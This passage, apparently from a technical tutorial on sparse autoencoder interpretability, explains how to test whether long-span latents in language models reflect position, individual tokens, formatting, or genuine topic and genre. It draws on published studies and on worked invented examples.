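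If a latent switches off at token 130 of every long text, or switches on there and stays on, the cause may be a position vector that the SAE can't handle rather than anything in the text. This failure could easily be mistaken for a finding about documents.

Many newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, use rotary position encoding, which changes this result. These models add no position vector to the residual stream. Instead, each attention head rotates the vectors that determine attention weights by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the head compares two tokens, the rotations partly cancel, so position affects the comparison only through the distance between them. The SAE therefore does not receive a position vector at the 2,000th token that was missing from its training.

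He et al. took SAEs trained on 1,024-token documents and ran them on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens. Over the last 1,024 tokens, the reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and the average number of active latents per token was 55 instead of 50. Some of the increase in both may not be due to length, because the long documents came from a different collection. These are also averages over all latents, so an individual latent could still behave quite differently at token 8,000.

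Rotary encoding doesn't remove position latents, because a model can still compute a token's position. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far. The first token then gets a weight of 1/10 at the 10th token and 1/1,000 at the 1,000th, so the amount of the first token's vector that the head copies forward indicates how far into the window the current token is.

### Position latents in Gemma-2-2B

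*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports a systematic search for position effects in Gemma-2-2B, a rotary model. The researchers ran the model on 5,000 windows of 1,024 tokens and computed the projection onto each dense latent's decoder direction at every token. They then measured how closely the projection followed position in the sentence, paragraph and context, approximated by the distance from the last full stop, the last newline and the start of the window, respectively.

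The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, which replaces both quantities with their ranks before correlating them. It detects any consistent rise or fall, whether or not it is linear. In each comparison, a group of latents was clearly separate from the rest, and the researchers classed a latent as a position latent if $|\rho|$ was above 0.4. They had about five million tokens, so even a trivial correlation would be statistically significant, and the size of the correlation matters more. Still, 0.4 is a modest threshold. Its square is 0.16, so a latent just above it has 84% of the variation in its ranks unexplained.

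Rank correlation also misses latents that peak in the middle of the window, so a low $\rho$ doesn't rule out a position effect. A latent active only between tokens 400 and 600 of each window depends entirely on position, but its $\rho$ would be close to zero because the rise and the fall cancel. Most of the position latents before GPT-2's first layer have this shape, peaking over a limited range.

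Latents that track position in the sentence or paragraph were prominent before layer 10, while latents that track position in the context appeared throughout the model's 26 layers. For a long-span latent in a middle or late layer, distance from the start of the context window is therefore the main position effect to check. In the early layers, all three kinds of position are worth checking, as are parts of speech, because some dense latents there track them.

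The sentence and paragraph groups overlap because a newline usually follows a full stop, so a latent that correlates with one distance tends to correlate with the other. The researchers counted a latent that passed both tests as a sentence latent, so their count of paragraph latents depends partly on that rule. One can check which group a latent belongs to by comparing its activations on sentences that open a paragraph and sentences in the middle of one. Only a paragraph latent should respond differently to the two.

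Newlines and full stops are also imperfect markers of paragraph and sentence boundaries. For one paragraph latent in layer 5, the researchers inserted extra newlines that changed only the formatting. The latent did not respond to them but still responded to the real beginnings of paragraphs. Only one example is shown, but it suggests that the model represents paragraphs as units of text. If so, distance from the last newline will understate how closely such a latent follows paragraphs in text with hard line breaks. Legal writing has full stops in the middle of sentences, in abbreviations such as "v." and "U.S.", so the measured distance from the last full stop would be shorter in court opinions than in news reports even if the sentences were equally long.

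Position latents may be harder to find by density in newer SAEs. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs for the Gemma 3 models with an extra penalty on latents that fire very often. The penalty doesn't change the language model itself, so if Gemma 3 represents position as Gemma 2 does, the SAE may have to spread that signal over several sparser latents, each covering part of the window. A search limited to latents above 10% density would then miss them.

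### Plotting activity against position

The easiest check is to plot a latent's average activation at each position over many documents, leaving out the first token. A flat line suggests that position has little effect on the latent. A steady slope, a peak or a sudden step should be investigated further.

*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* averages activations over all latents at each position in GPT-2 Small's context window. The average is unusually high at the first token. Across the rest of the window it rises and falls in about two cycles, which the author connects to the helical shape of GPT-2's position vectors. This pattern disappeared when the author set the position vectors to zero or shuffled them, which is good evidence that the vectors caused it. Changing the vectors works less well for testing a single latent, because it also makes the model worse at predicting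 text. A latent for French law might stop activating because the model can no longer process the French properly.

The plot should include all tokens, not just those with the strongest activations. In the experiments on previous-token heads, the test data had about 4,000 tokens at each position, so one position could supply all 2,000 of a latent's strongest activations. Over the full data, the same latents also fired very weakly on many other tokens.

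A single number can summarise the plot. The share of a latent's variance that position explains is

$$\eta_i^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_t\left(\mathbb{E}\left[f_i \mid t\right]\right)}{\mathrm{Var}\left(f_i\right)}$$

The numerator is the variance of the position averages, and the denominator is the variance over all tokens. The ratio is 1 for a latent whose activation depends only on position and 0 for one whose activation is unrelated to position. Unlike rank correlation, this measure detects peaks in the middle of the window, and unlike the position score, it is 0 for a latent that is equally active everywhere. Averages at single positions vary by chance, so the measure needs enough documents. With 400 documents, chance variation alone can produce a value of about 0.0025. Wider bins, such as quarters of the document, reduce the noise but can hide a narrow peak. The same formula works for position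 in the paragraph or sentence.

Both the plot and $\eta_i^2$ will make some genuine latents look like position effects. A latent for introductions fires near the start of a document and one for reference lists fires near the end, because that is where those sections appear. A latent for a subject may become more active over the first hundred tokens as evidence for the subject builds up. To distinguish these latents from ones that track token position, one has to move the same text to a different position in the context.

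### Moving the text

Three changes to a document separate most of the possibilities:

| What the latent tracks | 500 unrelated tokens in front | Opening removed | Paragraphs reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the window's start | Fires as it normally does at tokens 501 to 1,000 | Treats the new opening like the old one | Keeps its positions but fires on different words |
| Distance from the paragraph's start | Little change | Little change | Little change |
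| The document's subject | Little change after a short delay | Little change after a short delay | Little change |
| Introductions | Still fires on the introduction if the wording identifies it | Stops firing | Moves with the introduction |

Removing the opening is the most informative change for the introduction latent, because a position latent will fire on whatever text now comes first. None of the three changes can reveal a paragraph latent, since they all leave the paragraphs intact. That requires merging two paragraphs or splitting a long one at a sensible break. Inserting newlines at random places is not enough, as the layer-5 latent shows.

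The amount of text added before a passage affects which position effects a test can detect. One of the automated methods Gao and colleagues used to explain latents inserts a single padding token at the beginning and checks whether the response changes. A shift of one token will expose a latent tied to, say, the 40th position, but it will hardly affect a latent that strengthens gradually over a thousand tokens. Detecting that gradual effect requires a shift of hundreds of tokens.

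Putting text in front can also stop a latent from activating even if it does track document openings, such as titles or the salutations of letters. After 500 tokens of a recipe, "Dear Sir" may no longer look like the start of a document. Repeating the test with a document separator after the recipe helps, because the separator marks a new document but leaves the letter about as far from the start of the window. If the latent activates again, it probably tracks document openings.

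Removing the opening of a text shifts the later tokens, but it can also remove the evidence a latent responds to. For example, a latent for court opinions could stop activating because the heading that names the court is gone. A useful control is to replace the heading with unrelated text of the same token length, which keeps every later token in its original position. If the latent stops activating there too, the missing evidence is the more likely reason.

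Reordering paragraphs will disrupt latents that follow how a text develops, such as a story's resolution or an argument's conclusion. It can also disturb other latents by breaking references like "this ruling". Swapping two paragraphs in the middle causes less disruption than shuffling them all.

Another check is to run the latent on windows longer than those used to train the SAE. If it activates on the same passage at token 200 and at token 3,000, position is an unlikely explanation. If it doesn't activate at the later position, the result is hard to interpret, because all the latents of an SAE for a model like GPT-2 may stop activating there, including those that don't depend on position. Researchers should therefore measure the reconstruction error at those positions first, since a latent's inactivity is weak evidence where the SAE no longer reconstructs the model's vectors.

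### The invented latent

In the invented example, each of the 400 documents has 500 tokens and its own context window, so they all contain the same positions. A latent that depended only on position would fire in all of the documents or in none. The example's latent fires in 182, so it doesn't depend on position alone.

Position could still affect where the latent fires within those documents. Its firing rates in the four quarters are 11%, 12%, 12% and 13%. The variance of these rates is 0.00005, compared with a total variance of $0.12 \times 0.88 = 0.1056$ for a latent that is on 12% of the time, counting only on and off. The quarter a token is in therefore explains about 0.05% of the variance. The small rise may be real, since a latent that depends on evidence from the text would start firing a little late, but it is far too small to account for the latent's behaviour.

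Overall rates can hide opposite trends, such as a rise in court opinions and a fall in health stories, so the rates need a separate plot for each of the four groups. Separating the groups also matters for position within a paragraph, because newspapers use shorter paragraphs than courts do. Suppose the rank correlations of the latent's projection are 0.04 with distance from the start, 0.06 with distance from the last full stop and 0.09 with distance from the last newline, and no higher within any group. These are all far below 0.4, so if the plots by paragraph and sentence position also show no peak, position explains little of the latent's behavior.

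The last check puts one of the 500-token cookery articles in front of each document, which moves the document's own tokens to positions 501 to 1,000. The latent never fires on cookery, and the rates count only the document's own tokens. The latent fires on 11.5% of them, compared with 12% before. A latent that fired only at positions 441 to 500 would also have started at 12%, but would have fallen to zero.

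The latent could fire on different words without changing its total rate, so we need to compare the active tokens one by one. Suppose 22,000 of the 23,000 tokens now active were also active before. If the active tokens were chosen at random at the same rate, only about 2,800 would match. The net loss of 1,000 tokens averages five or six per document in which the latent fires. If the losses fall mostly near the beginning of documents, the cookery text probably still influences the first few vectors of the new document. Losses spread evenly through the documents would need another explanation, such as the model attending to the recipe throughout.

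## Checking for effects of tokens, wording and formatting

Even after position is ruled out, a latent may be responding to a single recurring token rather than to the document as a whole. Some tokens recur so often in one kind of text that a latent for one of them can fire from the first line to the last. Most lines of Python code begin with an indentation token, and every tag in a web page's source has an angle bracket. A novel may repeat its heroine's name hundreds of times, and words like "court" and "appeal" appear in nearly every paragraph of a judgment. A latent for any of these would fire in both halves of the same document and in few documents of other kinds, so its persistence lift would be close to the maximum. Moving the text would not distinguish such a latent from one that responds to the whole document, because the tokens move with the text.

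A latent can also depend on a few words without firing on them. For example, the pet latent that Kissane and colleagues studied was active on tokens that came after words such as "dog". Looking only at the tokens where a latent fires would miss this dependence, so one has to change the words and run the model again to find it.

### One sentence in two languages

Tokenisers build their vocabularies from frequent strings. Common English words get a token each, while words in less common scripts may break into letters or even bytes. A tokeniser with the necessary words in its vocabulary splits "The judge read the letter." into six tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. If the same tokeniser has no entries for Georgian and falls back on single bytes, the Georgian version, "მოსამართლემ წერილი წაიკითხა.", becomes 78 tokens. In UTF-8, the usual encoding for text, each of its 25 letters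 takes three bytes, and the two spaces and full stop take one each.

Every letter in the sentence starts with the same two bytes (E1 and 83 in hexadecimal), and only the third byte differs. A latent that fires only on those two bytes would be active on 50 of the 78 tokens, and on about the same share of any other Georgian text. It would never fire on plain English, so "Georgian text" would look like an excellent description. But some Vietnamese letters, such as "ạ", also start with E1. If the tokeniser splits those letters into bytes too, the latent will fire on them, which a latent for the Georgian language should not do.

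This latent's runs are only two tokens long because it misses every third byte. Filling the single-token gaps, as suggested earlier for run lengths, would join these runs into ones as long as whole words, up to 32 tokens here. This can make a byte detector look like a long-span latent.

The fragment count also changes how much text a span of a given token length covers. A run of 78 tokens covers one sentence of the Georgian text but 13 of the English. A 512-token chunk holds about 85 such sentences in English and between six and seven in Georgian. Comparing spans across languages therefore requires measuring them in a unit such as sentences or characters as well as in tokens. Most real tokenisers have some entries for scripts like Georgian, so the gap is usually smaller than in this example.

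### Latents for parts of speech

Some latents fire on a class of words rather than on particular tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* finds dense latents like this, mostly in the first few layers of Gemma-2-2B. The researchers ran the model on 10,000 sentences (about 200,000 tokens) from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English in which every word is tagged with its part of speech. Narrow classes such as verbs were poor predictors of when the latents fired. They then combined nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into one class of "meaningful words". For many dense latents in early layers, this class predicted firing with an AUC of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

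When the predictor is yes or no, the AUC is the average of the share of active tokens that belong to the class and the share of inactive tokens that don't. For example, a latent would score 0.8 if 90% of its active tokens were meaningful words and 70% of its inactive tokens were not. So part of speech explains much, but far from all, of when these latents are active.

A part-of-speech latent fires in every document, so its persistence lift should be near zero. It can still seem to represent a kind of writing, because some kinds of writing contain more nouns than others. If the latent fires on 60% of tokens in technical reports and 45% in dialogue (invented figures), comparing the averages would make it seem to represent formal prose. Comparing its firing rates in the two kinds of text on nouns alone, and then on verbs alone, would show whether any difference remains.

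### Why slow latents fire at punctuation

Luo and colleagues looked at which tokens activate latents with different rates of fading. They sorted the latents of their Persistent SAE into five equal groups by learned rate, and sorted tokens into six categories, including nouns, verbs and punctuation. For each group $q$ and category $c$ they computed

$$U_{q,c} = \frac{P(\text{token in } c \mid \text{latent in } q \text{ active})}{P(\text{token in } c)}$$

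A value above 1 means the group fires in that category more often than the category's frequency predicts. The faster latents fired disproportionately on nouns, and the slower ones on punctuation and conjunctions.

Luo and colleagues think that the model gathers context at these tokens, and they cite other work that found a lot of contextual information there. This fits Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that a full stop's vector summarises the preceding sentence. If the model does gather context at these tokens, a latent that fires on commas throughout a judgment may be responding to what the model has stored about the judgment.

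The result could also be an artefact of punctuation. Commas and full stops occur every few words in nearly all prose, so a latent that responds to the commas themselves will keep firing in any document, regardless of its content. One of Luo and colleagues' measurements is consistent with this explanation. They joined four sentences on different subjects and compared the activations of the slowest 1% of latents at every pair of tokens. The average similarity was 0.17 for two tokens from the same subject and 0.14 for two from different subjects, so the pattern of firing hardly depended on the subject.

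The signal that these latents accumulate over many tokens did separate the subjects, with a gap of 0.57 instead of 0.03. Some of that gap is automatic, because a running average makes neighbouring tokens alike, and neighbours in this sequence mostly share a subject. But a simple classifier could also identify the subject of new documents from the accumulated signal, which would not be possible if the latents only detected commas. It would also be unclear why training gave such latents slow rates, since a signal that only marks commas should be of little use in rebuilding the vectors between them.

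So the storage interpretation looks better for the group as a whole, but it may be wrong for any one latent. Latents in standard SAEs, which carry nothing forward, may also behave differently. One can check a single latent directly by comparing its activity on commas in different kinds of document. A comma detector will fire on about the same share of commas in each kind.

### Predicting activity from the current token

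The comma comparison extends to the whole vocabulary. The method proposed here is to compute the latent's average activation for each token in one set of documents and then use those averages to predict its activation in another set. If $v_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $\bar{f}_i(v)$ is the average for token $v$ in the first set, the share of variance that the current token explains is

$$R^2_{\text{token}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \left(f_i^{(t)} - \bar{f}_i(v_t)\right)^2}{\sum_t \left(f_i^{(t)} - \bar{f}_i\right)^2}$$

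The sums run over the second set, and $\bar{f}_i$ is the latent's overall average there. The two sets need different documents because many tokens are rare. A defendant's surname might occur in only one court opinion, so its average would reflect how active the latent was in that opinion. If both sets included tokens from that opinion, the surname would seem to predict the latent far better than it does.

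A value near 1 means that the latent's activation depends almost entirely on the current token. A low value is harder to interpret. The latent may respond to pairs such as "Supreme Court", which calls for averages over two or three tokens, or it may depend on earlier words, as the pet latent did.

For the invented latent, suppose we compute the averages on half of the 400 documents and test them on the other half. If we count the latent only as on or off, the current token explains 9% of the variance. Knowing only which 182 documents the latent fires in would explain 16%. Suppose also that the latent is active on 20% of the occurrences of "the" in court opinions and on 1% of those in newspaper health stories. The token is identical in both, so the difference must come from the text before it.

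*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a quicker measure, the share of a latent's total activation that falls on the 30 tokens that activate it most. The researchers computed it for every layer of Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, a small chat model from Google. Latents in the middle layers depended less on a few tokens than latents in the early and late layers, so the middle layers are a good place to start looking for document-level latents.

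### Changing the tokens but keeping the subject

Some dependence on wording only shows up when the text changes. The four changes below are proposals for long-span latents rather than established tests.

Shuffling the words of a document keeps its vocabulary but destroys its grammar. If a latent stays about as active as before, the vocabulary alone is enough to activate it. The latent may still represent the type of document rather than particular tokens, since people can also tell a shuffled court judgment from a shuffled recipe. If the latent stops activating, it may depend on sentence structure, or the model may be unable to process scrambled text. Shuffling whole sentences disrupts the text less, because it leaves every phrase intact.

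Formatting can be removed from texts that have it and added to texts that don't. For example, headings, paragraph numbers, indentation and section signs can be removed from court opinions and added to health stories. Adding formatting is more informative, because a latent that fires on a measles story only after the paragraphs are numbered is responding to layout. A latent that stops firing when the numbers are removed may still track the type of document, since the numbers help indicate that type. Extra line breaks should be tested separately, as in the newline test for paragraph latents.

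Respelling changes the tokens but leaves the words recognisable. Writing "PLAINTIFF" in capitals usually gives different tokens from "plaintiff". Splitting the word unusually, into "pl", "aint" and "iff", changes the tokens without changing any characters. Romanising the Georgian sentence would remove all of its E1 and 83 bytes. A latent that stays active after such changes doesn't depend on the original tokens. If it turns off, the model may have failed to recognise the word, since these token sequences are rare in training data.

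Translation replaces nearly every word while keeping the subject and the layout. A latent that stays active on both a court judgment in English and its French translation can't be detecting English words, although it could be responding to names, numbers or punctuation that the two versions share. If it is active only on the English version, it may be tied to English words or represent English legal writing. Distinguishing these two is part of testing for language.

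### Comparing with a randomly initialised model

A language model with random weights has learned nothing about subjects or genres. If SAEs trained on it and on the real model produce the same kind of latent, that kind of latent is poor evidence of anything the real model has learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared SAEs for trained Pythia models of many sizes with SAEs for models whose weights were randomised in several ways. In many settings, the two groups of SAEs had similar reconstruction metrics and automated interpretation scores. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely using random-model baselines, along with measures of how abstract a latent is.

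*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) offers a partial explanation for the readable latents of random models, attributing them to simple features, such as those that fire on a single token. It compares SAEs for the original Pythia-70M with SAEs for a copy whose weights are random except in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. The relationships among latents differed greatly between the two sets, while SAEs trained separately on the original model were much more alike. So a random model's latents can be easy to describe and still differ from those of the original model.

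*SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for SAEs, makes a similar comparison for Pythia-1B. The trained model's SAEs did clearly better than the random model's on most measures that use labelled data, especially sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents are enough to classify a text. They scored only slightly higher on automated interpretation. The random model's SAEs scored higher on one labelled measure, which checks whether disturbing the latents for one class affects only that class. Overall, this suggests that Heap and colleagues' result is due more to the weakness of automated scores than to the SAEs.

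The most useful comparison for long-span latents comes from the same work. Classifiers were right 94% of the time using the trained model's full vectors and 84% of the time using the random model's vectors. So most of the classification needed only the tokens and whatever mixing of them a random network does.

The proposed control for long-span latents is therefore to train an SAE on a randomised copy of the model, with the same settings, and measure persistence lift and within-document share on the same corpus. The random model may well produce long-span latents too. With small random weights, attention spreads almost evenly over the earlier tokens, so each vector contains a rough average of the words so far. In a court judgment, that average will contain a lot of legal vocabulary, and a latent for that vocabulary could stay active for pages. If the random model's latents are as persistent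 as the real model's, a long span would not be evidence that the model has learned to represent documents.

### Inserting cue words

The most direct published tests of wording effects are on latents for reasoning. Reasoning, like topic, is a property of a passage rather than a single word, but it tends to come with certain words, such as "wait" before a change of plan.

Ma and colleagues took SAEs for several open models and chose the 100 latents in each that best separated worked solutions from ordinary text in the Pile. They cut every text to 64 tokens and scored it by the latent's highest activation. For each latent, they found the tokens with the highest average activation and inserted three of them into the ordinary texts, at the beginning, at intervals, or in place of random words. In other versions, they inserted pairs or triples of tokens, or tokens along with the words that usually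 precede them.

They measured the effect with Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the latents responded to at least one kind of insertion. That range includes effects as small as $d = 0.2$, where two bell curves overlap by 92%. Between 23 and 66 of the 100 latents showed large effects, with $d$ of 0.8 or more. The latents had been chosen for how much they differed between worked solutions and ordinary text, and that difference averaged only 0.68 to 1.04, so for many latents a few inserted words had roughly as much effect as an actual piece of reasoning.

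Ma and colleagues suggest that sparsity may cause this. They apply the algebra of the flickering example to each component of a vector. A cue word always adds the same direction, but reasoning takes many forms, and the model may spread it over many directions. With the earlier cut-off of 2.5, a cue of length 10 along one direction is reduced to 7.5. Reasoning of the same length, spread evenly over 25 directions, has a component of 2 in each, which is below the cut-off, so all 25 become zero. In their simplified model, the amount left shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows.

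SAEs would have the same difficulty keeping topics and genres if models spread them over many directions. But if a model instead adds one common direction to every token of legal text, the SAE can keep that direction as easily as it keeps a cue word.

Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro 248 latents that barely responded to inserted words. Gemini guessed what each latent detects, then tried to disprove the guess by writing texts that fitted it but contained no reasoning, and by paraphrasing the reasoning passages that had activated the latent most. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it reached half of the latent's maximum activation, and a paraphrase counted if it stayed below 5% of that maximum. After up to ten rounds per latent, Gemini classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning latent. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

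A search this persistent might find counterexamples to the interpretation of almost any latent. Running it on a latent whose meaning is hardly in doubt, such as the Arabic latent, would show how strongly a counterexample should count against an interpretation. The counterexamples are valuable either way, because each is a text that anyone can check.

The insertion test works better on long-span latents if the score leaves out the inserted tokens and counts activity on the rest of the text. If the score is the highest activation, a latent that fires only once, on the inserted word, counts as responding. A latent that fires on the inserted word "plaintiff" and nowhere else is detecting the word, but if it stays active for the next hundred tokens, the model has carried something forward from that word.

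### Removing the cues, or keeping only the cues

Wang and colleagues used a language model to write and then change whole passages. The model wrote 500 passages of about 280 to 420 words for each of five kinds of reasoning, including planning, cause and effect, and backtracking. For each SAE, they used 400 passages of each kind to choose one latent for that kind, and set a cutoff that at most 5% of ordinary documents exceeded. The model then rewrote each of the other 100 passages in two ways. The cue-free version kept the reasoning and the broad topic but used none of the usual cue words. For example, a hiker might find a bridge closed and take the valley path, with no use of "wait" or "actually". The cue-only version kept the cue words and the setting but dropped the reasoning, so "wait" might occur in a request to wait by the door.

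On backtracking passages rewritten to remove cues, the latents from both token-level SAEs exceeded the cutoff less than 5% of the time, no better than the rate the cutoff allows for ordinary documents. A latent from an SAE trained on averages over chunks of text detected 66% of these passages. On the original passages, however, the Temporal SAE, a token-level SAE of the kind Bhalla and colleagues designed, had the highest recall across the five kinds of reasoning.

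Wang and colleagues also average the share of cue-free passages detected with the share of cue-only passages correctly rejected. A detector that never fires scores 50% on this measure, since it misses every cue-free passage and rejects every cue-only one. The standard token-level SAE scored 46.6% and the Temporal SAE 25.9%. A score of 25.9% means that the Temporal SAE's latents fired on cue-only passages about 48 percentage points more often than on cue-free ones, so they responded much more to the words than to the reasoning.

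The comparison between SAEs is not quite fair, because Wang and colleagues built the rewrites around the words that activated the token-level SAEs. They removed those words from the cue-free versions and kept them in the cue-only ones. The chunk-level latents may depend on other words that the rewriting left alone. The test also follows only one latent per kind of reasoning, and another latent in the same SAE might have done better. Despite these limitations, the results still count against the token-level latents that Wang and colleagues chose, since a latent for backtracking should detect backtracking whichever words are missing. Neither study selected its latents for staying active across long spans, so we can't assume the rates apply to latents for topic or genre.

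### Replacing and inserting twenty legal terms

The invented latent fires in 90 of the 100 court opinions and 5 of the 100 health stories. An investigator picks 20 legal terms on which it is often active, such as "plaintiff", "appellant" and "affirmed", and replaces each with an everyday phrase of similar meaning throughout the opinions. The latent now fires in 68 opinions. When the investigator inserts the same 20 terms into the health stories and counts activity only on the stories' original tokens, the latent fires in 9 stories instead of 5.

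Changing any words in a text can affect a latent, so the replacement needs a control. Suppose replacing 20 equally common words with no legal meaning lowers the count from 90 to 86. Then about 18 of the 22 lost opinions are due to the legal terms. The rise in the health stories is less certain. If the latent switched on in four stories and off in none, that is as lopsided as four fair coin tosses all landing the same way, which happens one time in eight.

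Counting a document as active if the latent fires anywhere in it also hides partial losses. Suppose the share of active tokens falls from 26% to 21% in the 68 opinions that remain active. The terms then have a small effect even in opinions where the latent fires without them. If removing headings, paragraph numbers and indentation leaves 87 of the 90 opinions active, formatting matters less than the terms.

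So the 20 terms contribute to the latent's activity but can't explain most of it, and they are rarely enough to activate it alone. Other legal words might still be enough to activate it, since court opinions contain hundreds of them, from "statute" to "hereby", and the investigator replaced only 20. Repeating the test with longer lists would show whether the count keeps falling. If replacing 200 terms brought the count down to 10, the latent would be responding to legal vocabulary in general. If the count levelled off at around 65, something else would be keeping the latent active, such as the subject or the kind of document.

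## Testing for topic, genre and language

The word-replacement test does not show whether the invented latent responds to law as a subject, to the way courts write, or to something else that court opinions share. A text's topic is what it is about. Its genre is a kind of document with a purpose and a conventional form, such as a court opinion, a recipe or an obituary. Its register is the style of language that fits a situation, such as formal, technical or chatty. Its language is English, French and so on. Its source is where it came from, such as a website or a publisher, which often leaves traces in headers, footers and layout.

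In ordinary corpora, a text's topic is usually correlated with its genre, formatting and source. Court opinions, for example, discuss law in formal prose with case captions and numbered headings, and a corpus may take nearly all of them from one website. A latent labelled "law" could respond to the subject, the captions, or the banner on every page of that website, and its activity on the corpus would look much the same in each case.

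Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, found coincidences like this in 5,000 texts from the Pile. Latents for questions and answers tended to fire in the same documents as latents for software, because many of those documents came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Latents for biography went with latents for lists of categories, because the documents were Wikipedia articles. They measured co-occurrence with normalised pointwise mutual information:

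$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln\left(p_{ij} / (p_i\, p_j)\right)}{-\ln p_{ij}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of documents in which latent $i$ fires, and $p_{ij}$ is the share in which latents $i$ and $j$ both fire. NPMI is 1 if the two always fire together and 0 if they are unrelated. Computing it between the latent under test and every other latent takes little compute and can show what coincides with the supposed topic, but a high cutoff will miss some coincidences. Suppose a second latent fires on case captions, which occur in all 100 of the invented court opinions and nowhere else. It shares 90 documents with the invented latent, but their NPMI is only 0.46 because the invented latent also fires in many other documents. That is below 0.6, one of the cutoffs that Jiang and colleagues used.

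### Pooling activations into a document score

A topic is a property of a whole document, but a latent has a separate activation at every token. To compare documents, one must pool these activations, or combine them into one score per document. Jiang and colleagues use the latent's highest activation in the document. Other options are the mean activation over all tokens and the number of tokens with activations above a threshold. The table applies all three methods to made-up documents, with a threshold of 4.

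| Document | Maximum | Mean | Count above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens, activation 2 on 300 of them | 2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 500 tokens, activation 6 on 20 of them | 6 | 0.24 | 20 |
| 5,000 tokens, activation 6 on 20 of them | 6 | 0.024 | 20 |
| 5,000 tokens, activation 6 on 200 of them | 6 | 0.24 | 200 |

Activity is steady over most of the first document, as one would hope for in a long-span latent. The document ranks first by the mean but last by the maximum and the count. The maximum is good for detecting a brief mention, and the mean for detecting a property that holds throughout a text.

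Document length affects each score differently. The count grows in proportion to length if the kind of text stays the same. The mean doesn't grow, but a single legal paragraph counts for a tenth as much in a document ten times as long. The maximum tends to rise because a longer document has more chances of containing a high value. If activations on active tokens were independent and followed an exponential distribution with mean 1, the average maximum would be 4.7 in a document with 60 active tokens and 7.0 in one with 600. Court opinions are usually much longer than news reports, so with maximum pooling, a latent unrelated to genre can score higher on court opinions. Cutting all documents to the same length removes this problem, which is why the invented documents all have 500 tokens.

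Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Model Directions, Not Words*, use counts. For document $d$ with $N_d$ tokens, the count for latent $i$ is

$$c_{d,i} = \sum_{j=1}^{N_d} \mathbb{1}\left\{f_i(\mathbf{x}_{d,j}) > q_i\right\}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The threshold $q_i$ is the 80th percentile of the latent's non-zero activations on the SAE's training data, so only the strongest fifth of its active tokens count. This threshold adjusts for differences in typical strength between latents and excludes weak activity that may be noise. If the invented latent's activations in the corpus resembled those in the training data, 4,800 of its 24,000 active tokens would count, or about 26 in each document where it fires.

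The threshold works better for finding topics across a corpus than for testing a single long-span latent. A latent that stays at its 60th percentile through a whole contract gets a count of zero. It is safer to report the mean or the share of active tokens alongside any count or maximum, and to check whether these measures lead to the same conclusion.

### Latents as the vocabulary of a topic model

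Zheng and colleagues needed these counts for topic models, programs that find recurring themes in a collection of documents. The classic example, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. The model generates each word by drawing a topic from the document's mixture and then a word from that topic. Fitting the model means inferring the topics and mixtures from word counts.

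Mechanistic topic models use SAE latents in place of words, so each topic is a list of latents. Three versions were tried on an SAE for Gemma-2-9B. The version based on LDA uses each latent's share of all the latent counts in a document. The second treats a latent's count as the number of successes out of the document's $N_d$ tokens, since a latent can count at most once per token. The third divides each count by $N_d$ and groups similar documents. All three therefore adjust for document length, but in the LDA version a latent's share can fall just because other latents became more active.

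GPT-4.1 then chose which of two models' topics better described a document. A latent-based model ranked first in 14 of 16 combinations of dataset and topic format. On congressional bills and Wikipedia articles, over 70% of the topics from the latent-based version of LDA correlated at 0.5 or more with a topic from ordinary LDA. So for texts like these, word counts capture much of what the latents capture. On poems and short Reddit comments about emotions, almost none of the topics matched.

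A "topic" in such a model can be any set of latents that tend to occur together, including a set for a genre or a tone, so belonging to a topic doesn't show that a latent represents a subject. Zheng and colleagues count this breadth as an advantage, and they suggest that some of their new topics in newsgroup posts capture styles such as argumentation. Before fitting, they had a language model remove latents that looked spurious or merely grammatical. This is sensible for producing a readable summary of a corpus, but someone testing a single latent can't assume its description is correct.

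### Are SAEs themselves topic models?

Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, argue that training an SAE already amounts to fitting a topic model. They start from LDA and replace its words with vectors. In their model, a document's embedding, a single vector $\mathbf{x}$ for the whole text, is the sum of many contributions plus noise. Each contribution has a random strength and points roughly in the direction of a topic drawn from the document's mixture. If the contributions are many and small, and every contribution from topic $k$ points exactly along that topic's direction $\mathbf{d}_k$, the sum depends only on the total strength $a_k$ of each topic.

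With suitable assumptions about how likely different strengths are, the best estimate of those strengths is the one that minimises

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left\|\mathbf{x} - \sum_k a_k \mathbf{d}_k\right\|^2 + \gamma \sum_k a_k, \qquad a_k \geq 0$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the model favours small totals. This has the same form as the L1 training loss, with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2\gamma$. A similar derivation gives the TopK and BatchTopK rules.

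The result supports reading latents as parts of a mixture, where several combine to describe one text, but it is much weaker evidence about any single latent. An L1 penalty amounts to assuming that small activations are more likely than large ones, whatever the vectors represent. The same mathematics would apply to an SAE trained only on vectors at commas, and its latents would be "topics" only in the sense that they are components of a mixture.

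The SAEs in their text experiments also take one embedding per document, so each latent has one activation for the whole text. A per-token SAE takes one vector per token instead, so the derivation describes a mixture at that token and gives no reason to expect a latent to stay active at the next one. It also assumes that the strengths of different topics are independent given the mixture, which is doubtful for latents that regularly fire together.

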